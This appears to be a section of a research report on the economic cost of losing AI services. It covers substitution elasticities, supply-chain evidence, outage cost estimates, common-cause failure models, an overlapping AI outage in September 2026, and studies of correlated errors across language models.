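Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Hulten's theorem, which is exact only for very small changes, implies that a 1% fall in the productivity of either would cut output by about 0.04%. However, a large failure of the electricity supply would do much more damage than one at Walmart. Baqaee and Farhi derive the next term in the approximation, which depends on how easily users can replace the input, how the sectors connect and how freely workers and equipment can move.

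Economists measure ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When an input's relative price rises by 1%, its users cut the relative amount they buy by about $\sigma$%. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of costs, a fraction $x$ of it remains after a failure, and the supply of everything else stays the same. In a standard model, output as a fraction of normal is then

$$Y = \left(0.01\,x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + 0.99\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

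or $x^{0.01}$ when $\sigma = 1$. The output lost is as follows.

| Ease of replacement, $\sigma$ | 10% of the input lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 0.10% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.11% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.2 (hard) | 0.13% | 3.4% | 68% |

The loss is nearly the same in all four cases when a tenth of the input disappears, and Hulten's theorem works well. But when nine tenths disappear, the hardest input to replace causes about fifty times the loss of the easiest. An analyst could therefore learn very little from small AI shortages about the effects of a large one.

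Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.23% if oil's share of sales is held at its original level, and by 0.61% if the calculation allows for the rise in that share as oil became scarce. A rising share of sales during a shortage is evidence that buyers can't easily do without the product.

They also note that different sectors' products tend to be hard to substitute for one another, while firms within a sector can usually replace each other. For AI, losing one provider could therefore cost less than one would expect from its sales if customers can switch, and losing all of them together could cost far more. The losses also depend on how much time customers have to switch, since a company that could replace a model in three months may have no replacement in the first hour.

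### Evidence from the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 gave economists a rare chance to measure how losses spread between firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output, so firms elsewhere suffered mainly through their links to the area. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) used a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms. It compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms more distant from it in the supply network.

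| Firms outside the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms in the area | 3.8 |
| Suppliers of firms in the area | 3.1 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Customers suffered at least as much as suppliers, which is evidence against the version of the inoperability model in which losses pass only from customers to suppliers. The losses also shrank slowly with distance along the supply chain, as a customer's customer lost nearly three quarters as much growth as a direct customer.

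Growth in the four prefectures fell by 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by their share of the economy gives a national loss of only 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues fitted a model of the whole network to the data and estimated a national loss of 0.47 points. Japan's growth had averaged 0.6% a year over the previous decade. Without links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the loss in their model would have been 0.21 points, so those links more than doubled the loss.

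The national estimate depends on the model as well as the data, and other researchers attribute much of the lasting damage to the loss of electricity after the earthquake. The comparison between firms is stronger evidence, but it doesn't give a multiplier for AI, because the earthquake destroyed factories and equipment, while a provider that recovers from an outage usually has all its equipment intact. A withdrawal of access lasting months would be more comparable to the earthquake.

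### The cost of losing satellite navigation

GPS and similar systems resemble AI services in that many organisations use them without knowing it. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) estimates what the UK would lose if all these systems failed. Flytkjær, Sabri and their colleagues at the consultancy London Economics went through the uses one at a time, interviewed more than 20 experts and put a value on each loss where they could. They estimate that satellite navigation benefits the UK by £13.6 billion a year, and that a failure would cost £1.4 billion if it lasted 24 hours and £7.6 billion if it lasted seven days.

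A week's share of the yearly benefit is about £260 million, so losing the service for a week costs 29 times what the service adds in a week. The benefit is measured against the best alternative Britain could have built if satellite navigation had never existed, while the loss is measured against whatever alternatives people have when the service fails, which may be much worse.

For example, a skilled farmer steering without satellites overlaps each pass of the tractor with the last by about 30 cm, and satellite guidance cuts this to 4 cm. Flytkjær and Sabri assume that farmers who have relied on guidance for a decade would do twice as badly as the skilled farmer, which doubles the estimated weekly loss from £10.1 million to £20.2 million. They had anecdotes from experts to support this, but no recent large experiment on lost skills. They also assume that a one-week failure would reduce the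 yield from a third of the year's cereal harvest by 13%. This accounts for £159 million of the £224 million estimate for agriculture, and the assumption seems high for a failure in a typical week.

For other uses, the estimated loss depends on what backup is available. Port operations would lose £1.3 billion because automatic cranes would stop, with no alternative. Finance would lose nothing because stock exchanges and trading firms own clocks that stay accurate for more than a week without satellites. Between the 2017 and 2021 versions of the study, wider use added about £1.17 billion to the estimated loss, and better backups removed almost the same amount.

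### The cost of losing a cloud

Estimates of losses from cloud outages come mostly from the insurance industry. In July 2026 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, and the insurance firm Parametrix published *The Cost of Downtime*, based on the cloud use of British companies of all sizes. According to Parametrix (2026), a 24-hour failure of Amazon's cloud region in Dublin would cost these companies about £1 billion in revenue, and a failure of its region in Northern Virginia about £650 million.

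These figures cover only companies that use the failed region directly. If a payroll company went down, its own lost revenue would count but its customers' unpaid wages would not. But lost revenue can also overstate lost output, since some customers will buy the next day instead.

Computer Weekly reports that 11% of British companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, but that these companies account for 64% of revenue. An estimate that multiplied their number by the average company's revenue would therefore miss most of the exposure. The London insurance market Lloyd's and the risk modeller AIR Worldwide modelled how a cloud failure would affect 12.4 million American businesses, instead of relying on the cloud providers' market shares.

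Estimates made after real failures are no more precise. For the Amazon outage of October 2025, the risk modeller CyberCube expected insurers to pay between $38 million and $581 million, a 15-fold range (Insurance Post, *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact*). Insured losses also leave out much of the harm. Zywave's *AWS Outage Could Be a Moderate Loss for Insurers and Reinsurers* (2025) explains that policies typically start to pay for interrupted business only after eight to 12 hours, and many services were back by then. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide in July 2024, Parametrix estimated the damage to Fortune 500 companies at about $5.4 billion, and Gorelick (2024) reported that the vast majority of the total damage would be uninsured.

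### Why there is no figure for AI

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the loss of AI services. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports a figure of around $100 billion in direct damages from an "AI catastrophe", but that figure covers harm done by AI, not losses from having to work without it. Even for such harm, *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) finds no consistent system for tracking incidents and their costs.

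The first obstacle is that national accounts do not treat AI as a separate industry. Spending on AI falls under dozens of headings, including data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and professional services. The council's office program, for example, counts as software whether or not it uses an AI model to read the letters. AI therefore has no row or column in the tables from which analysts would calculate $A^*$.

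The tables would also go out of date quickly. The newsletter Import AI, describing a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, puts the growth of the American AI economy at 2,000% a year. At that rate, a year-old table would show less than a twentieth of current AI activity.

Analysts could get round the missing row with a method from *C-SWIM* (2026), which estimates the economic loss if an extreme solar storm damaged satellites. It uses a separate table in which $\delta_{sj}$ is the fraction of sector $s$'s productivity that depends on satellite service $j$. If $D_j$ is the fraction of that service lost, the sector's total shock is

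$$\alpha_s = \sum_j \delta_{sj} D_j.$$

As an invented example, suppose 4% of the finance industry's productivity depends on AI customer service and 6% on AI coding tools. If the customer service stops completely and the coding tools run at half strength, $\alpha$ is $0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07$. An industry that adds £1 billion of value a day would lose £70 million a day directly. *C-SWIM* then uses Ghosh's method to estimate how such losses spread across 13 sectors.

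The values of $\delta$ for AI are missing, and each would differ between the first hour, day and week of an interruption. Studies of real interruptions can supply some of these values, but only for the tasks and durations they cover.

Surveys of AI's benefits can't fill the gap, because the benefit of a technology, such as satellite navigation, is a poor guide to the cost of losing it. A firm that replaced ten clerks with an AI system of the same cost and output has gained nothing, but it would lose all ten clerks' work if the system stopped. So although nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment, their firms might still lose a lot without it.

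## Whether rival AI services fail at the same time

An organisation with two AI providers loses little in an outage if the second one is still working. The value of this redundancy depends on how often both providers are down at once. If each is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. An organisation with only one provider would be without service for about 88 hours a year.

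### The beta-factor model

Two providers may rent the same cloud or send their traffic through the same network company. If that shared component breaks, both stop, although neither brought the other down. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the 1970s, engineers working on nuclear safety systems devised a simple way to allow for it, the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures have a shared cause and disable every component at once, while the rest strike each component independently. If each provider is down a fraction $p$ of the time, two providers are down together for a fraction

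$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, the probability that both services fail at the same time is $0.001 + 0.000081$, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent, even though nine in ten still are.

| Arrangement | Hours a year without any provider |
|---|---|
| One provider | 88 |
| Two providers, independent | 0.9 |
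| Two providers, $\beta$ = 10% | 9.5 |
| Three providers, $\beta$ = 10% | 8.8 |
| Two providers, $\beta$ = 5% | 5.2 |

Adding a third provider barely helps, because the shared failures disable that one too. Halving $\beta$ helps much more. A company with two providers on the same cloud would therefore do better to replace one with a provider on a different cloud than to add a third on the same cloud.

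The model is crude because a real fault in a shared cloud may stop one customer and only slow another. It also needs a value for $\beta$, which has to come from outage records.

### What the providers' own records show

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outages and incidents at eight services that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had reported on their status pages up to August 2024. The median incident lasted 1.3 hours at ChatGPT and 0.9 hours at Claude, but a few long ones raised the averages to 3.6 and 3.2 hours. About 6% of OpenAI's incidents and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day.

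These durations only roughly match what users experienced. On 10 April 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to rise at about 17:30, but OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, so the official duration omits about the first 26 minutes. OpenAI then took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the fault and ten minutes to repair it. Other official durations are too long, because providers keep an incident open while they check that a repair is holding. Checking took up 68% of ChatGPT's recorded resolution time.

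Services from the same provider often failed together. Anthropic's API had an outage on 24 of the 29 days when the Claude chatbot had one, so neither was a good backup for the other. OpenAI's services failed together less often, with an API outage on 31 of ChatGPT's 63 outage days.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different providers and concluded that customers could use one provider to back up another. However, their data are also consistent with a weak correlation. ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days, but on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24%. If the two services had failed independently, about three shared days would have been expected, and the probability of seven or more would have been about 4%. But both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which makes shared days more likely by chance. If every outage had fallen on a weekday, four or five shared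 days would have been expected, and the probability of seven or more would have been about 15%. The two companies' APIs shared only one outage day, compared with about two expected by chance.

Outages on the same day are also less serious than simultaneous ones. Two three-hour outages that start at random times on the same day overlap a little less than a quarter of the time. ChatGPT had no recorded outage on 22 of Claude's 29 bad days, so a Claude customer with ChatGPT as a backup would have been well protected.

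Services can also fail together because people use them at the same hours. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Suppose two services are each down 1% of the time, but all their downtime falls within the same eight hours of the day. Each is then down for 3% of those hours. If their failures are otherwise independent, both are down for 0.09% of those hours, or 0.03% of the whole day. That is three times the 0.01% expected if independent failures were spread evenly across the day, even though the services share no component.

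### Faults in shared components

Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud during the period that Chu and colleagues studied, yet they never had an outage on the same day. Chance alone would have produced only about two such days, so finding none is weak evidence about how risky a shared cloud is. Faults that engineers have traced to their source are better evidence.

A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed Windows computers at many otherwise unrelated companies that used its security software. A company that ran the software on both its main and backup computers could lose both. Computers with other operating systems kept working.

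Amazon's October 2025 outage began with a timing error in the automated system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* reports that the error left the database's address for the Northern Virginia region blank, so other programs could no longer find it there. The failure spread to the systems that start new servers, distribute traffic and check users' identities, and it lasted more than 14 hours. It disrupted ChatGPT, although Chu and colleagues had listed OpenAI as a customer of Microsoft's cloud. Knowing a provider's main cloud is therefore not enough to rule out a shared failure.

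A month later, a change to a database's permissions at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare distributed the file throughout its network, where it crashed the software that handles traffic. The main disruption lasted just over three hours. Cloudflare's many data centres gave little protection because they all received the same file. Two AI companies that relied on its network could have become unreachable together, even if their models and computers were entirely separate.

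Tauschek also describes a failure that spread from one supplier to another. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a policy update to its systems around the world within seconds. Blank fields in the update triggered a software defect, and many Google Cloud services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare's storage system relied on an outside supplier that failed in the same incident, and several Cloudflare services, including one that runs AI models, had trouble for nearly two and a half hours. A customer that used Google and Cloudflare as backups for each other could have lost both.

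Many AI outages start inside one company. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI had about 30 minutes of API errors after an internal scheduling system ran a large batch of queued infrastructure changes at once. A rival's model would have been a good backup that afternoon. To estimate $\beta$, an analyst would have to separate the outages that started inside a provider from those that did not. This is difficult because only 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected came with a later explanation of the cause.

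### Counting complaints

Newer figures come mostly from user reports. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, analysed 471 days of American reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a day as seriously disrupted if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

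Claude had 39 of the 51 disrupted days, and the other three services had 12 between them. The way Ookla set the threshold probably explains many of Claude's. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, when they began to arrive steadily. The quiet months make up about 195 of the 471 days, so the median for the whole period falls among the least busy days of the later months. By 2026 Claude had many more users, and a modest fault could produce ten times that number of complaints.

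ChatGPT had only two such days, although it had four of the five largest daily totals in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. It normally receives so many complaints that even a serious fault may not push reports to ten times the median. The rise from 6 to 51 days is therefore poor evidence that AI services became eight times less reliable. It also doesn't show whether they failed together, because Ookla's total counts each service separately. If the other services' 12 days had fallen at random in the quarter, about five would have coincided with one of Claude's 39.

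Official uptime figures can understate disruption. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that on 4 September 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's availability over the previous 90 days as 99.64%, while Anthropic gave 99.4% for the Claude website, which implies about 8 and 13 hours of downtime respectively. But OpenAI has counted a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes, according to Chu and colleagues. If it still did so, and every outage was partial, ChatGPT's 8 hours would mean about 26 hours of disruption for at least some users. OpenAI also gave its coding tool Codex 100% for the same 90 days, although it had listed four parts of Codex as affected by an incident the day before.

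### The outages of 3 September 2026

That incident was part of the clearest case so far of rival AI services failing together. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco, and accounts differ by a few minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 returns errors |
| 13:23–13:26 | Errors begin in several other Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and through its API |
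| 14:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 14:45–15:15 | Outside monitors record more failures in Google's Gemini API |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 15:49 | Most Claude models work again, except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
| 16:16 | Claude's outage ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident after a further period of errors |
| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

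Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that the three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes. That figure includes the whole of OpenAI's incident. The overlap was 34 minutes if only the routing error is counted.

The outages were partial. Anthropic listed versions of its Mythos, Fable and Opus models as affected in the main incident, but not Sonnet 5, which had recovered half an hour earlier. OpenAI listed ChatGPT and Codex as affected, but not its API. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, noted that Google never reported a Gemini outage, despite a rise in complaints. Chinese models also stayed available. 快科技's *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时！智谱X平台发文：我们还在线* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, posted "We are still up" during the outages. The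 article also reports that the coding tool Cursor lost some functions because the models it relied on had failed.

The number of complaints was a misleading measure of the damage. Notebookcheck reported that complaints in the United States peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, but Claude's main outage lasted 170 minutes, five times as long as the routing error. ChatGPT had far more complaints probably because it has far more users. Complaints rose before the companies posted their notices, so they can still help date the start of an outage.

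All three companies said little about the causes. OpenAI blamed the routing error and posted a notice on its incident page that it has published a write-up. An Anthropic spokesperson cited an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. SpaceXAI blamed the outage at its Memphis computing centre. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis or which partners it was apologising to.

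### Shared infrastructure, displaced users or coincidence

Many people suspected a cloud or network company at first. A popular theory was that Microsoft's East US region was to blame, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's official incident history. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

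The Memphis centre is a better candidate, at least for Claude and Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents a data centre there, Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month. The two services also failed within seven minutes of each other. If Grok had one such outage a week at a random time, only about one Claude outage in 700 would begin that close to one of Grok's. A fault in Memphis would also explain why only some Claude models failed, since Anthropic also uses several other companies' infrastructure.

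There are reasons to doubt that the outages had a shared cause. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that SpaceX let all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic and that its two other data centres are more than ten miles away. If Grok was running at those other sites, a single fault would have had to affect more than one site, perhaps through a shared power supply or network. Sonnet 5 had trouble almost an hour before Grok did, so something may already have been wrong at Anthropic. Anthropic had blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different problem on 28 August but made no such statement this time.

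According to ITPro, some users on the social network X suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok might have overwhelmed ChatGPT. The timing makes this unlikely, because OpenAI fixed the main problem at 15:17 by correcting a route, while Claude and Grok were still down and their users still had a reason to go elsewhere. Displaced users may have contributed to the later errors, for which OpenAI gave no cause at the time.

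Gemini better fits the idea that users leaving a failed service can overload its rivals. Outside monitors recorded failures in Gemini's API that began about two minutes after ChatGPT's routing error and ended about two minutes before OpenAI fixed it. ChatGPT has so many users that even a small share of them could strain a rival. But Google has not confirmed a problem, and a network fault that affected both companies would produce the same pattern.

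The three outages could also have been a coincidence, but how surprising that would be depends heavily on how often each service has an outage this long. Suppose each service has one three-hour outage a week, starting at a random time. All three would then be down together about once in 20 years. If all the outages started within the same eight hours of the day, this would happen about once in three years. If each service had only one such outage a month, at random times, it would happen about once in 1,600 years.

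A mixture of causes would require much less coincidence, and it seems the most likely explanation on the present evidence. If the Memphis fault stopped both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's problem has to be a coincidence. Notebookcheck counted 36 OpenAI incidents in July and 19 in August. At those rates, the chance that at least one would begin during Grok's outage of 3 hours and 37 minutes is between 9% and 16%, although many of those incidents were probably smaller than this one. Nobody has publicly confirmed this explanation, and neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI has said that Claude was running on the computers that failed.

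The companies' uptime figures do little to show whether the services fail independently. If ChatGPT and the Claude website did, these figures would imply about three minutes of joint downtime in 90 days, far less than the 34 or 93 minutes of that one morning. But if both companies count partial outages at 30% of their length, and all their outages were partial, the expected overlap rises to about half an hour. One unusual morning is also weak evidence about the long-run value of $\beta$, especially since people chose to study it because the services had failed together.

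### What failover can and cannot fix

On 3 September, failover would have helped many customers for at least part of the outage. A customer that switched from one of the failed Claude models to ChatGPT at 13:26 would have needed it for 170 minutes, until Claude recovered. ChatGPT had no reported problem for the first 77 of those minutes. A customer that switched to OpenAI's API or to Claude Sonnet 5 might have had service throughout.

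This assumes that the switch works. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, with $\beta$ at 10%, and the switch fails one time in ten when it is needed. The customer is then without service for

$$0.00108 + 0.1 \times (0.01 - 0.00108) \approx 0.0020,$$

or 0.2% of the time. That is about 17 hours a year, compared with 9.5 hours with a perfect switch. An unreliable switch can therefore do nearly as much harm as the failures that the providers share.

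Half of Claude's incidents in the data from Chu and colleagues lasted less than an hour, so a company whose engineers need an hour to change providers by hand would gain nothing from its backup in those cases. Ticong points out that a program built for one provider's API can switch automatically only if someone has set this up in advance. Ticong suggests removing the main model from a workflow to test whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their instructions.

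Work by AI agents is harder to move to a backup service. A chatbot user who gets an error can ask the question again, but an agent may fail after several minutes, when it has already changed files or sent messages. If the backup starts over, it could send the messages twice. Tauschek recommends saving the agent's progress outside the provider's systems and designing each action so that repeating it has no further effect.

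Failover also can't help when the main provider and the backup depend on the same failed component. Tauschek advises companies to record the cloud, region, network and identity service behind each model before they count two models as independent. Notebookcheck recommends a model that runs on the customer's own computer, because it works without a provider or an internet connection. Such a model is less capable than the best online ones, so it suits tasks where a weaker answer is better than none. A backup that works in a test at a quiet hour may still fail in a large outage, when many other customers switch to it at once.

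A company can avoid the biases of complaints and status pages by sending test requests to both of its providers every few minutes and recording when each one fails. Tauschek recommends testing the exact models and functions the company uses. The log would measure how long both providers were down together, but a good estimate of $\beta$ would take years. If the joint downtime is 9.5 hours a year and a typical joint outage lasts three hours, there are only about three joint outages a year. Combining the logs of a thousand companies would not help much, because companies with the same two providers would mostly record the same three outages.

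## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A model that is working normally can make the same mistake everywhere at once, as in the example of the ten lenders in the first section. Suppose the government changes a housing benefit rule, and 200 councils use programs built on a model that finished training before the change. If each council receives 50 letters a day and 4% of them depend on the new rule, the model could give 400 wrong answers a day while its provider's status page shows no problem. Automatic failover would not start because the model is still running, and another company's model may also have learned the old rule.

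Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, or on several that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field has the same variety.

### Why everyone may choose the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without the unexpected shocks that people usually worry about in a monoculture, such as the new benefit rule. In the paper's model, firms take turns, in random order, hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that all firms share, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

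Suppose two firms choose among three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks the same candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Both put the two ordinary candidates in random order. The chances of hiring the outstanding candidate are as follows.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
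|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had. When the algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate last, both firms miss that person. If the firms use separate evaluators, the second has a good chance of hiring an outstanding candidate the first missed.

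The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If it ranked the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time and second 15%, two firms sharing it would hire that person 85% of the time, more often than with their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for two firms and under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but still produces the bad outcome. But the losses in their numerical examples are small, about 4% in one case and about 0.2% in another, with three firms. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

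Earlier work left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half the best possible total quality of hires, provided that no hire has negative value and every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They consider this reassuring, but this worst-case guarantee covers only the quality of hires, not what happens to a person whom every firm wrongly rejects.

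*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines an error in which all $k$ models fail the same individual, and shows how it can arise when a group is missing from shared training data. Suppose one in every 1,000 borrowers belongs to a small group that repays reliably but looks unusual on paper. A random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. If ten lenders train their models on the same set and it misses the group, all ten may reject the group's members. If each lender collects its own 1,000 records, the chance that all ten sets miss the group is about 1 in 22,000. Training ten models on the same set with different random starting points would not fix this, because none of them would have any information about the group.

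### Do rival companies' models fail alike?

AI companies train their own models, but on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much the resulting models differ. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

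When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, the models chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. For the résumés, the researchers calculated the difference between each model's ratings and human ratings. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies.

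More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 points more agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a basic architecture mattered more, with 7.6 points more agreement.

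On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer made unusually similar mistakes. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. The match suggests that they may share an underlying model, so comparing errors could help auditors find dependencies that vendors have not disclosed.

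### A simulated hiring market

Kim and colleagues then used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere ($0.75^{20}$). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may include rejections that weren't harmful.

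The results changed when each firm had one post to fill and each applicant could take only one job. With 30 firms and 60 applicants, the number of people hired did not depend on how many models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, the applicants it ranked highly received many offers and could choose among them, so the people hired got jobs they preferred more, on average, than under any other arrangement. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

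Among the arrangements that used AI, firms got the worst results when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They got the best results using the latest model from each of several companies, although those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. In this simulation, therefore, accuracy mattered more to employers than variety among the models. The comparison relied on human ratings of only 450 pairs of résumés and jobs, and how well a person fits a job is partly a matter of opinion.

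### Allowing for tempting wrong answers

The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally attractive, which they rarely are. If 75% of wrong answers to a question were one tempting option, 15% another and 10% the last, two models that erred independently would still choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2$). Tempting options alone could therefore produce the Helm result.

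Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a baseline that allows for this. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated $C$, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. If the models are wrong with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the share expected by chance is

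$$C_{\text{exp}} = \frac{p_i p_j}{p_i+p_j-p_i p_j}\,h,$$

where $h$ is the probability that two wrong answers to a question match. They estimated $h$ for each question from the other 36 models, so a tempting option raises the baseline. The final score is

$$\kappa = \frac{C-C_{\text{exp}}}{1-C_{\text{exp}}},$$

which is 0 when the pair shares no more wrong answers than expected and 1 when the two always fail identically. For example, if each model is wrong 20% of the time and $h$ is 0.6, the expected share is 6.7%. An observed share of 20% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.14, which is close to the average that Tieman and Markou found.

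They also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a title or a pun, and used two methods to measure how much the models' answers differed. The first was a standard measure of difference in meaning. The second used a file-compression program. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns, which may reflect similarities in how the models generate text. To remove similarities that came only from using the same characters, they repeated the compression measurement on scrambled versions of the answers and subtracted the part of the similarity that the scrambled versions explained.

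Model pairs that differed more on the compression measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Average $\kappa$ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. It barely changed with difference in meaning, from 0.141 for the most similar pairs to 0.139 for the most different. A company choosing a backup model would therefore learn little about shared mistakes by checking whether its answers differ in meaning from the main model's.

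But the compression measure is only a weak guide. After allowing for accuracy and difference in meaning, its rank correlation with $\kappa$ was −0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models by this measure makes a combined system more reliable.

### How many independent models are there?

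If $N$ models' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of models has error correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2\,(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$. Independent models would achieve the same variance with a smaller number of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

This effective number equals $N$ when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. It can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many models there are.

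In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small models bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent models. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them count as about 2.2. Markets with 5 to 40 copies of the same model were 66% to 70% accurate, no better than one copy working alone.

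Part of the correlation came from preference training, in which developers adjust a model to produce the kinds of answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Companies commonly use preference training to make models more helpful, so they may also be making the models more alike. However, the questions came from a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common than in ordinary work.

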